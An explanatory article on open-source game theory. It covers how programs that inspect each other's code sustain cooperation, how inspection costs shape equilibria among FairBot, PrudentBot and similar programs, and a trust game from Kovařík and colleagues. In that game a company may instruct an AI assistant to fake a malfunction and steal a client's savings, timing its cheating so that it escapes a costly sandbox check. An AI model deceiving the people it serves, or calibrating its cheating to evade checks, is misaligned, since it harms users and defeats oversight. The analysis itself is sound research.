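# Do Inspection Costs Matter When Advanced AI Agents Face High Stakes?

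## Programs that read each other, and the price of reading

Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read one another's code before they act. A human negotiator mostly has to guess what the other side will do, but a program can, in principle, find out by reading the other side's code, which changes what two self-interested players can achieve together. Reading the code takes computing time, which costs money, although much of the theory treats it as free. An agent that skips the reading saves that money.

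Programs that read each other were long studied only in theory, because people had to write them by hand and had little reason to. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models wrote programs that parsed their opponents' code and adapted to it. Developers are also designing payment systems that would let AI agents hire and pay one another. Whether an agent should pay to check its counterpart has therefore become a practical question.

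### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space while keeping their own closed.

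Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, R, P and S. T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for being the cooperator whom the other player cheats. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A convenient set of numbers, which Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, also uses, is 3, 2, 1, 0:

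| The player's payoff | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. The other player reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Repeated play can prevent this, because a player who cheats loses a future partner. In a one-shot game with no reputation at risk, the usual conclusion is that both defect.

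### How reading makes cooperation possible

Tennenholtz changed the game so that each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other before it chooses. He then proposed a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, the texts match, both cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to another program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a *program equilibrium*. He also proved that in any game of this type, programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player at least as much as it would get if the others set out to punish it.

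Reading makes cooperation possible but not certain. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

The text-matching program is also fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the two copies defect against each other. Critch notes that a version in C++ and a version in Python would do the same. Ideally, a program would respond to what its counterpart will do, regardless of how the counterpart's code is written.

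### Four programs

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built programs of this kind out of mathematical proofs. A program's code determines its behaviour, so a second program can look for a proof of a statement such as "this program will cooperate with me". Four programs from their paper are enough for most of the arguments about inspection costs:

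- **CooperateBot** always cooperates and never reads anything.
- **DefectBot** always defects and never reads anything either.
- **FairBot** cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.
- **PrudentBot** does what FairBot does, except that it defects against CooperateBot.

FairBot and PrudentBot are *conditional cooperators*, meaning they cooperate only if inspection shows that the counterpart will cooperate too. If the proofs are sound, nobody can cheat them.

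Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they have enough time to search for proofs. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so finding a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about statements of this kind, guarantees that such a proof exists. The cooperation is not obvious, because each FairBot is waiting for a proof about the other and it looks as if neither can go first. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw face the question without hints got it wrong at first, himself included.

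PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs, one that its counterpart will cooperate with it and one that the counterpart would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects and takes the 3. This can seem rude. Barasz and colleagues respond with a deliberately silly example, a Prisoner's Dilemma between a person with a cold and the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put the person in hospital, but nobody thinks the person should infect their friends in return. The person owes the virus nothing, because it would have behaved the same way regardless.

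The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program, using the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 and leaving out the cost of reading.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot's row has the highest number in every column, so if reading had no cost, there would be no reason to submit any of the other three programs. But PrudentBot only ties for first place, and each tie is with a program that reads less. DefectBot also gets 3 against CooperateBot, and CooperateBot also gets 2 against FairBot, both without reading anything. Against another PrudentBot, FairBot gets the same 2 with one check, while PrudentBot makes two. If reading has any cost, however small, the program that reads less does better in each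 of these cases.

### What counts as inspection

*Inspection* means any check of a counterpart's program or model before acting. The crudest kind is comparing two texts, and the most demanding is searching for a proof. An agent can also run the other program and watch what it does, but if both programs do this, each starts a copy of the other, which starts a copy of the first, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, showed how programs can simulate each other and still cooperate. According to Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computing than proof. They reply that a well-chosen order of search can make proof take less.

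Any real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's version of FairBot only considers proofs up to a length limit, k. If k is too small, FairBot cannot complete even the easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and it defects against a harmless counterpart, as it would with no search at all. Critch and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other side will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot prove that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0, again as it would without searching. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages by their estimate, it finds the proof and defects.

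Inspection also has to reveal the relevant parts of the other agent's program. Duclaux and colleagues point out that agents usually see only part of one another. For example, a company may let outsiders query its model without showing them the model's internals, or an agent may know only that its counterpart comes from the same family of models. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing anything the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. An agent in that position would learn nothing useful however much it checked.

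### The cost-to-stakes ratio

The *inspection cost*, c, is the money, computing or time the inspector spends on one inspection, measured in the same units as the payoffs. The *stakes* are the payoff differences that depend on whether the parties cooperate. The *cost-to-stakes ratio* is c divided by the relevant difference. A short calculation shows why this ratio matters.

Suppose a player meets a stranger who is a DefectBot with probability q and a FairBot otherwise. The player has three options, and its average payoff from each is:

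- cooperate without looking: (1 − q)R + qS
- defect without looking: P, because DefectBot and FairBot both defect against it
- inspect, then cooperate only with a FairBot: (1 − q)R + qP − c

Inspecting beats blind cooperation when q(P − S) > c, which is the same as c/(P − S) < q. It beats blind defection when (1 − q)(R − P) > c, or c/(R − P) < 1 − q. The cost appears in both conditions only as a fraction of a payoff difference. (The two differences are not the same one, which is why "the stakes" needs a definition in each model.)

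With payoffs of 3, 2, 1, and 0, both differences equal 1. If c is 0.05, inspecting is the best option whenever the chance of meeting a DefectBot is between 5% and 95%. If c is above 0.5, inspecting is never the best option.

Multiplying every payoff and the inspection cost c by 1,000 leaves both fractions unchanged, so the best choice stays the same. A game for thousands of dollars with a $50 check is equivalent to one for a few dollars with a five-cent check, at least for a player that cares only about its average payoff. Adding 100 to every payoff also changes nothing, because the differences between payoffs stay the same. But if the payoffs are multiplied by 1,000 and c stays at 0.05, inspecting becomes the best option for any chance between 0.005% and 99.995%. Larger stakes favour inspection only to the extent that its cost grows more slowly than the payoffs.

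### Two views of the cost

One view is that for capable agents the cost of inspection is too small to matter. Checking a counterpart takes computing, which is cheap, and the decisions that people worry about most are those in which a lot depends on whether the other side keeps its word. If a check costs $10 and trusting a cheat would lose $1 million, checking is better than blind trust whenever the chance of a cheat exceeds one in 100,000. An agent that can see this will pay the $10. A more capable agent may also be better at checking, and AI systems may find it easier than people do to show each other what they are going to do.

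On the other view, inspection costs matter because most dealings between agents are likely to be small and frequent, and a cost that is trivial next to $1 million can be large next to a fraction of a cent. When two FairBots meet, each pays c to confirm that the other will cooperate, while a CooperateBot would cooperate without checking. Over millions of such meetings, even if none is important on its own, the agents that skip the check earn more, their owners run more of them, and cheats can exploit a population that never checks.

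These views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different interactions. Which view fits a given case depends on how large the inspection cost is relative to the stakes, whether that cost rises with the stakes, and whether anything selects among agents.

The ratio has to be measured, and it varies enormously. In the payment traffic behind *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), the median payment was $0.007, while the assumed cost of having a person review one was $1.00. An automated check would cost far less.

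Whether the cost rises with the stakes is harder to settle, because agents and their designers choose how carefully to check. *TessPay* (2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that requires extra independent evidence and a longer wait for transactions above $1,000, and treats cost as secondary at that level. *RAILS* (2026) has a similar rule, with quick settlement for dealings that expose little and intensive checks for those whose stakes justify them. Both papers describe designs and don't record what agents spent on checking, but they suggest that c rises with the payoffs. If c grows more slowly than the payoffs, the first view still holds for large decisions. If it grows as fast, raising the stakes does not make the cost matter less. Barasz and colleagues warned that even the finite versions of their programs might need intractably long computations.

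The second view also depends on selection, which is separate from either number. Selection needs many agents, a record of what each earns, and someone who replaces the poor earners with copies of the good ones. Companies that run thousands of purchasing agents might well do this. But a single agent that makes one very large decision may have no rival to compare its earnings with, and then saving c does not make careless agents more common.

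## How a checking cost changes which programs survive

Even when reading was free, programs that read less tied with PrudentBot in several match-ups. *Replicator dynamics* is the usual tool for working out what such ties lead to. It models a population in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. The model doesn't require anyone to reason, and it roughly fits a company that keeps copying whichever of its agents earn the most.

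### When checking is free

Duclaux and colleagues ran these dynamics on eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S. The programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a FairBot that only considers proofs up to a certain length. TitForTatBot runs its counterpart against CooperateBot and copies what the counterpart does there.

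They found three groups of equilibria. In one, everybody cooperates and earns 2, and in another, everybody defects and earns 0. The third is a single mixture of CooperateBot and two more elaborate programs, in which 11 out of 18 meetings end in mutual cooperation and the average payoff is 1.5. They then let 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations evolve, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and in 955 of them it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

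These three programs all cooperate with one another, so each earns exactly 2 whatever its share, and the dynamics favour none of them. The only limit on the mix is that CooperateBots can't make up more than two thirds of the population. Above that share, a DefectBot would earn more than 2, because it earns 3 from every CooperateBot it meets and 0 from the other two programs.

The tie depends on checks not reducing a program's payoff. In this experiment, payoffs depend only on the two moves, so DupocBot loses nothing by searching through every proof up to its length limit. (Duclaux and colleagues proved what each search would return, because running the searches is computationally impractical.) If each proof search or simulation reduced the payoff of the program running it, CooperateBot would still earn 2, while DupocBot and TitForTatBot would earn 2 minus the deductions for their checks.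 CooperateBot's share would then grow in any population that had settled into the tie, until there were enough CooperateBots for DefectBots to survive by exploiting them.

A checking cost would also make it harder for a population to recover from defection. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to disrupt cooperation, one of which cooperates with everybody except DupocBot, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. Most of the others were still defecting at the end of very long runs. DupocBot had become rare in them, and a rare DupocBot gains only when it happens to meet another copy of itself. With free inspection, its share still grows slowly. If checking had a small cost at each meeting, its share would shrink once it was rare enough.

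*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), which used machine-checked proofs to work out the outcomes among nine programs, also found a broad range of cooperative equilibria that the ordinary game lacks. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) found similar results for strategies in plain English. Each player's strategy is a document that everyone can read, and a language model decides what it implies against a given counterpart. Strategies that share with cooperators and take from exploiters did best. Always sharing and always taking were only *weakly* dominated, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. That advantage is fragile because the strategies sometimes tie, and a charge for reading would turn a tie into a win for the strategy that doesn't read.

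### Charging for each level of reasoning

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, added such a penalty to the model in a post that GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, lists under 5 June 2018. He used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and deducted an amount from each program's payoff in proportion to how deeply it reasons about the other program. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't reason, so they lose nothing. FairBot looks for a proof about what its counterpart will do, which is one level of reasoning, so it loses c. PrudentBot loses 2c because part of its check concerns what can and cannot be proved, which takes a second level.

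With c = 0.1, the row program earns the following against each column program. The best reply to each column is in bold.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | **3** | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | **1.9** |
| **PrudentBot** | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Two FairBots each earn 1.9. Either player could switch to CooperateBot, still get cooperation, and save the 0.1 checking cost. Once one player is a CooperateBot, the other does best as a DefectBot, which earns 3. The best reply to a DefectBot is another DefectBot. Starting from two PrudentBots only adds a step, because the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot.

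The result is the same for any c above zero, not only 0.1. If c is one billionth, CooperateBot still scores one billionth more than FairBot does against a FairBot. The FairBot pair therefore stops being an equilibrium, and among these four programs the only pair left in which neither player gains by switching is two DefectBots. Garrabrant believed that this holds for all programs of this proof-based kind, but had not proved it.

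### The mixture that survives

So far each player has picked a single program. In a population, or for a player who randomises, a mixture of programs can be stable against switching even when no single program is. Garrabrant found such a mixture that preserves nearly all the cooperation.

Suppose the population has no DefectBots, and write x for the share of CooperateBots and y for the share of PrudentBots. The rest are FairBots. Average earnings are then:

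- CooperateBot: 2 − 2y, because it gets 2 from everyone except PrudentBots, who give it 0
- FairBot: 2 − c, because it cooperates with everyone and pays for one level
- PrudentBot: 2 + x − 2c, because it gets an extra 1 from each CooperateBot and pays for two levels

The mixture can persist only if all three programs earn the same payoff. Setting CooperateBot's payoff equal to FairBot's gives y = c/2, and setting PrudentBot's equal to FairBot's gives x = c. The mixture is therefore a share c of CooperateBot, c/2 of PrudentBot and 1 − 3c/2 of FairBot, and each program earns 2 − c.

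A DefectBot that enters this population gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from every other program, for an average of 1 + 2c. That is no better than 2 − c as long as c is at most 1/3. A reader of the post found another equilibrium that uses all four programs when c is between 1/4 and 1/3. It merges with Garrabrant's mixture at exactly c = 1/3, consistent with that limit.

The average payoff of 2 − c is the same as in a population of only FairBots, so adding CooperateBots and PrudentBots doesn't lower it. Checking reduces the mixture's average payoff by slightly less than c, and cheating reduces it by the remainder. Cheating happens only when a PrudentBot meets a CooperateBot, which is c² of all meetings.

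Garrabrant had expected DefectBot to be the only equilibrium, and he explained why it isn't in terms of punishment. CooperateBots free-ride on FairBots, which bear the cost of keeping cheats away. FairBots in turn free-ride on PrudentBots, which bear the cost of keeping CooperateBots in check. PrudentBots don't need a further program to punish FairBots, another to punish those who fail to punish FairBots, and so on, because what a PrudentBot gains from CooperateBots covers the cost of its second level.

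To break the mixture, a program would have to do as well against the three programs as PrudentBot does, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against CooperateBot, while using only one level of proof. Garrabrant proved that no proof-based program can do this. FairBot differs from CooperateBot only in that its search for a proof sometimes fails, and one level of proof cannot establish that a search fails, so a program using one level cannot tell the two apart.

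### How large the shares are

The same steps work for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. If FairBot pays c and PrudentBot pays 2c:

- CooperateBot's share is c/(T − R)
- PrudentBot's share is c/(R − S)
- FairBots spread in a population of DefectBots only if their share is above c/(R − P)

The last formula comes from comparing what DefectBots and FairBots earn when no other programs are present. A DefectBot earns P. A FairBot earns P against DefectBots and R against other FairBots, minus c in both cases, so it earns more than a DefectBot only if it meets other FairBots often enough that the extra R − P, averaged over all its matches, exceeds c.

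With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, T − R and R − P are both 1, so c is also the cost-to-stakes ratio. The numbers for three values of it are:

| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| PrudentBots | 5% | 0.5% | 0.00005% |
| FairBots | 85% | 98.5% | 99.99985% |
| Average payoff | 1.9 | 1.99 | 1.999999 |
| Meetings in which one side cheats the other | 1% | 0.01% | one in a trillion |
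| FairBots needed to spread among DefectBots | 10% | 1% | 0.0001% |

When the ratio is a tenth, one agent in ten is a naive cooperator, which anyone running a market would notice. When it is one in a million, the population is in practice all FairBots. A population of a million agents would then include only one CooperateBot and half a PrudentBot, and with numbers that small, chance matters more than payoffs.

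The answer can depend heavily on which payoff difference counts as "the stakes." Suppose an honest deal earns each side $10, cheating earns $10.50, being cheated loses $90, and no deal earns nothing. A check costs five cents. That is small next to the $90 loss or the $10 gain, but CooperateBot's share depends on T − R, the extra 50 cents that a cheat earns over an honest trader. The mixture has 10% CooperateBots and 0.05% PrudentBots. FairBots can spread among DefectBots from a share of 0.5%.

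The game with the smaller temptation has more CooperateBots because only PrudentBots keep their numbers down, and PrudentBots depend on the T − R they gain by cheating CooperateBots. When that gain is small, PrudentBots need many CooperateBots to survive. The mixture in this example breaks down once a check costs more than about 45 cents, because CooperateBots are then common enough for DefectBots to survive too.

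### Whether a population finds the mixture

An equilibrium is a set of shares at which nothing changes, but a population may never reach it or may not stay there. Garrabrant simulated the replicator dynamics with all four programs to see what happens from other starting points.

Universal defection is stable in his model because a few FairBots among many DefectBots rarely meet one another, and checking lowers their payoffs. But the basin of attraction of defection (the set of starting populations that end there) appeared to shrink as c shrank. For small c, nearly all starting populations ended up in a cycle instead.

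For most of the cycle, almost everyone is a FairBot. CooperateBots start from a tiny share and grow slowly, because their only advantage is saving the checking cost c. Once they are common, PrudentBots multiply quickly by cheating them. When the CooperateBots are nearly gone, PrudentBots still bear the cost of a second level of checking that no longer earns them anything, so FairBots replace them and the cycle repeats.

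DefectBots also gain when CooperateBots are common, but usually less than PrudentBots do, because FairBots cooperate with PrudentBots and defect against DefectBots. With c = 0.01 and a population split evenly between CooperateBots and FairBots, a PrudentBot earns 2.48 and a DefectBot earns 2. DefectBots earn more than PrudentBots only when CooperateBots make up more than 98% of the population. DefectBots also die off faster while FairBots dominate, so far more PrudentBots than DefectBots are left to exploit the CooperateBots when they come back. While FairBots dominate, a DefectBot earns 1 and everyone else earns about 2. A PrudentBot earns only c less than a FairBot, so with c = 0.01, DefectBots fall behind FairBots about a hundred times faster than PrudentBots do.

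Garrabrant also tried a second model, in which new agents arrive one at a time and permanently adopt the program that would earn the most against the agents already there. Unless the population started with very few FairBots and PrudentBots, the newcomers alternated among FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot, and none chose DefectBot.

He did not prove the cycle or the shrinking basin, but reported that his simulation "seemed to show" them. When a reader asked for the code, he did not release it, saying it would be easy to rewrite. He also found by simulation that the good mixture is itself unstable, with small disturbances growing in a very slow outward spiral. This instability can be checked by hand.

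The three programs in the mixture form a game of rock-paper-scissors. CooperateBot does better than FairBot in a population of FairBots, FairBot does better than PrudentBot in a population of PrudentBots, and PrudentBot does better than CooperateBot in a population of CooperateBots. *Ternary Plots*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives a test for such games. The mixture is unstable if the product of the three winning margins is smaller than the product of the three losing margins. Here the winning margins are c, c and 1 − 2c, and the losing margins are c, c and 2 − 2c, so the difference between the products is c²(1 − 2c) − c²(2 − 2c) = −c². This is negative for every cost above zero, which confirms Garrabrant's outward spiral.

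The same calculation gives c²(T + S − 2R) for general payoffs. The spiral therefore goes outward whenever a cheat and its victim together earn less than two cooperators, as they do in most dealings where cheating destroys some value.

The spiral is slower when the checking cost c is smaller. One unit of time here is how long a program needs to multiply its share by about 2.7 when it earns 1 more than the average. Near the mixture, one turn of the spiral takes about 2π/c units, and the disturbance grows by a factor of about 1 + πc/2 on each turn. With c = 0.1, a turn takes about 70 units and adds nearly a fifth to the disturbance. With c = 0.01, it takes about 630 units and adds 1.6%. With c at one in a million, a turn takes over six million units. Other changes, such as a new version of the software, can easily override selection that weak.

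The simulations are also limited because they contain only four programs. Garrabrant's proof covers every proof-based program, but it addresses only whether one player would gain by leaving the mixture. A population might still behave differently if a fifth program started out common. Barasz and colleagues proved that for any two proof-based programs that ever behave differently, a third exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no such program is safe from every possible addition. In the experiment by Duclaux and colleagues, adding spoiler programs changed the outcome, and adding two more proof-based programs reversed that effect. One of the two was a close relative of DupocBot that the spoilers did not target, and with both present every population reached full cooperation again.

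### What a check should cost

Garrabrant used a fixed cost per level, but readers of his post objected that real checks vary in cost. Proving something about CooperateBot, which is one line long, should cost less than proving something about another FairBot, which itself searches for proofs. They suggested making the cost depend on the length of the counterpart's program, the length of the proof, or the time it takes to find and check the proof.

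The objection is right about real programs, but accounting for it barely changes the mixture. The population is mostly FairBots, so most checks are of FairBots, and the cost of checking a CooperateBot hardly matters. Suppose that FairBot's cost is 0.001 to check a CooperateBot and 0.02 to check anything else, and that PrudentBot's costs are double these. The same equations then give 1.96% CooperateBots and 0.98% PrudentBots, compared with 2% and 1% under a flat cost of 0.02.

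Changing PrudentBot's cost relative to FairBot's has a larger effect. PrudentBot's share depends on FairBot's cost, because that is the cost a CooperateBot avoids. CooperateBot's share depends on PrudentBot's extra cost over FairBot, which is the cost of the second level of checking. If the second level cost ten times as much as the first, there would be ten times as many CooperateBots as when the two levels cost the same. Using a flat cost per level hides this effect, and nothing in the model justifies assuming the two levels cost the same.

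Readers also suggested that agents could store results. If an agent checks a program once and uses the result in 100 meetings, the cost per meeting falls to a hundredth, so a ratio of 0.1 becomes 0.001. This works only if the program it meets next time is the same one and behaves the same way. A program with a counter could cooperate until it was common and then start to cheat, and a stored result would not protect against this unless the original check had covered the counter.

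An inspector can also lower its checking cost by learning less. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information each program got about which of the eight programs it was facing, measured as the fraction of its uncertainty removed. Each program cooperated only if the probability it put on counterparts it would cooperate with reached a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, every population ended in mutual defection when 47% of the uncertainty was removed, and in full cooperation when 48% was removed. With a threshold of 50%, the switch came at 14%. With a threshold of 100%, cooperation required removing all the uncertainty.

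The information was free in this experiment too. If it had carried a cost, that cost would have been wasted at the 47% level but worthwhile one percentage point higher. So c is better understood as the cost of a check good enough to change what happens, and a less costly check may have no benefit.

### If PrudentBot cannot finish its check

The good outcomes in Garrabrant's result all depend on PrudentBot cooperating with FairBot and with itself. It does so in the original theory, where programs can search for proofs of any length. Real programs can search only for proofs of limited length, and it is not known whether PrudentBot still cooperates under that limit.

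PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot only after proving that the FairBot would defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation finds nothing, so PrudentBot has to prove that a search fails. This step needed a second level, which PrudentBot gets in the version by Barasz and colleagues by moving to a slightly stronger system of logic. A program with a length limit has no such option. If both programs stop at length k, PrudentBot needs a proof of at most length k that another search of length k finds nothing, and such a proof may be longer than k.

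Duclaux and colleagues traced this to an open problem in logic: roughly, whether a proof system can show, in about k symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length about k. They found that if the short proof exists, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with itself, as Garrabrant assumed. If it doesn't, PrudentBot and DupocBot defect against each other, as do two PrudentBots.

In the second case, PrudentBot behaves exactly like DefectBot towards all four of Garrabrant's programs but incurs 2c in checking costs. It can never do better than DefectBot, so it dies out, and the mixture that depended on it disappears.

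CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot remain. These three also have an equilibrium with a lot of cooperation. Setting their earnings equal gives FairBot a share of one half, DefectBot a share of c and CooperateBot the rest, with everyone earning 2 − 2c, only c less than before. But this equilibrium is also unstable, and there is no longer a PrudentBot to exploit the CooperateBots before the DefectBots do. CooperateBots replace FairBots, and DefectBots then replace CooperateBots. For any cost above zero, universal defection is the only stable equilibrium among these three programs.

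## How much cheating remains when one side can pay to check

In Garrabrant's population, no program decides how often to cheat, and the number of cheats rises and falls with what they earn. A company that rents out an AI agent decides how often the agent cheats, and can take into account how likely its clients are to check. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out what happens when a client can pay to learn in advance what the agent will do.

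### The trust game

The paper's main example has a client, Alice, with $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company, Bobble, offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant does its job, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instead have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take both the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice can hand over the money or decline the offer.

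If a trusting client has no way to check, Bobble earns six times as much by cheating her as by serving her honestly. Alice expects to be cheated and walks out, so both get nothing when each could have had $25,000.

Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code. Alice can now pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox and see whether it will steal. Kovařík and colleagues model this by adding one move, *simulate*, to Alice's options. A player who simulates pays c, learns exactly what the other side will do, and then makes the best reply to it. Alice's best reply is to trust an honest assistant and walk out on a dishonest one. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

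| | Bobble is honest | Bobble cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

It isn't stable for Alice always to simulate and Bobble always to be honest. If Alice is sure that Bobble is honest, she can save $7,000 by not simulating, but if she never simulates, Bobble cheats. So if they do business at all, Alice must sometimes simulate and sometimes trust Bobble without checking, and Bobble must sometimes cheat. Players randomise only between options with the same expected payoff, which is enough to work out how often Alice simulates and how often Bobble cheats.

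Let d be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice's average payoff is:

- if she trusts blindly: 25(1 − d) − 100d
- if she simulates: 25(1 − d) − 7

The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Either way, Alice earns $16,250 on average.

Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest, whether or not Alice simulates. Cheating earns $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Both options average $25,000 when Alice trusts blindly one time in six, so she simulates five times in six. Both sides do better than if Alice walked out.

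Most of Bobble's attempts to cheat fail. Bobble cheats in 7% of deals and Alice skips the simulation in one sixth of deals, so cheating succeeds in about one deal in 86. On average, Alice still earns $8,750 less than the $25,000 she would get if she could trust Bobble completely. About $5,830 of the shortfall is what she spends on simulation, $1,750 is profit she misses when Bobble is dishonest, and $1,170 is stolen savings.

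### What the check is worth

The 7% comes from the same condition as in the stranger's case, where inspecting beat cooperating blindly once the chance of a cheat times the loss exceeded c. The stranger's chance of cheating was fixed, but Bobble chooses its own and raises it to the point where inspecting and cooperating blindly are equally good for Alice. If Bobble cheated any more often, Alice would inspect every time and cheating would earn nothing.

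Kovařík and colleagues express this with the *value of information*, which is how much more a player would earn on average by seeing the other side's move for free before choosing. They prove that whenever a player simulates sometimes but not always in equilibrium, the value of information equals the simulation cost c. If it were lower, the player would never simulate, and if it were higher, the player would always simulate.

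In the trust game, Bobble cheats with probability d. When d is below 20%, Alice would trust Bobble without a check, so the value of information is $100,000 × d. When d is above 20%, she would walk out without a check, so checking helps only if it shows that Bobble is honest, and the value of information is $25,000 × (1 − d). The value therefore peaks at $20,000, when d is 20%, and Alice would never pay more than that for a check.

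### Other gains and losses

The same steps work for any amounts. Write G for what the client gains from an honest deal and L for what a cheat costs her. If the two sides do business:

- the other side cheats at a rate of c/L
- the client earns G − c(G + L)/L on average
- this equilibrium exists only while c is at most GL/(G + L)

The last formula holds because the client can always walk out and get 0, so her average payoff can't be below 0. With G = 25 and L = 100, the limit is 20, or $20,000, which is also the peak value of information.

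| Cost of the check | $20,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often Bobble cheats | 20% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| How often it succeeds | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.17% | 0.017% |
| How often Alice simulates | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Alice's average payoff | $0 | $16,250 | $23,750 | $24,875 |
| Bobble's average payoff | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Dividing the client's payoff by G shows that she loses a fraction c/L + c/G of her gain. For Alice this is 7% + 28%, or 35%. The game therefore has two cost-to-stakes ratios, and the larger one matters more to the client.

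Suppose a client could lose $1 million to a cheat but would gain only $100 from an honest deal. If a check costs $10, the other side cheats only once in 100,000 deals, but the client still loses a tenth of her gain. If the check costs $100, she is better off refusing the deal, even though the check costs only a ten-thousandth of what she could lose. Cheating is rare because the possible loss is large, but checking is worth paying for only if the possible gain is large enough to cover it.

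### Why Alice doesn't check more when checking is cheap

In the table, Alice simulates Bobble five times in six whether a check costs $20,000 or $100. Her checking rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, so it depends only on Bobble's payoffs, and Bobble doesn't pay for the check. Here those payoffs mean that Alice trusts Bobble without checking 25/150 of the time, or one time in six. When the price falls, Bobble cheats less.

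Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this for every two-player game with a finite number of moves. As c changes, the simulating player's strategy stays the same and the other player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of breakpoints where the equilibrium itself changes. In the trust game, $20,000 is one of these breakpoints.

By the same logic, punishing Bobble can, oddly, lead to more successful thefts. Suppose Bobble pays a $50,000 fine, which doesn't go to Alice, whenever a simulation reveals a cheat. Alice now needs to simulate only 62.5% of the time to keep Bobble indifferent. Bobble still cheats 7% of the time, because that rate depends on Alice's payoffs, and Alice still earns $16,250. But because Alice simulates less often, successful thefts rise from 1.2% of deals to 2.6%. This result depends on both sides knowing each other's payoffs and calculating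 perfectly. Real clients might keep checking as often as before, in which case the fine would deter Bobble.

### The equilibrium in which Alice walks out

Alice and Bobble may still do no business at all. If Alice is sure that Bobble will cheat, simulating would only confirm what she already believes, so she neither pays for it nor hands over the money. Bobble then gains nothing by being honest. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, whether the simulation costs $7,000 or one cent.

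In general, an equilibrium of the original game remains one after simulation is added if the cost c is at least as large as the value of information in that equilibrium. When the other side's move is certain, the value of information is zero, so the equilibrium remains at every cost. There are also equilibria in which Alice walks out even though Bobble would cheat less than 100% of the time, and a cheaper check eliminates some of these. With a $7,000 check, Alice walks out without looking only if Bobble would cheat at least 72% of the time, and with a $100 check that threshold rises to 99.6%.

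A low cost-to-stakes ratio makes the good equilibrium better, but doesn't determine whether the two sides reach it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any available before, but they don't prove that the players will end up there.

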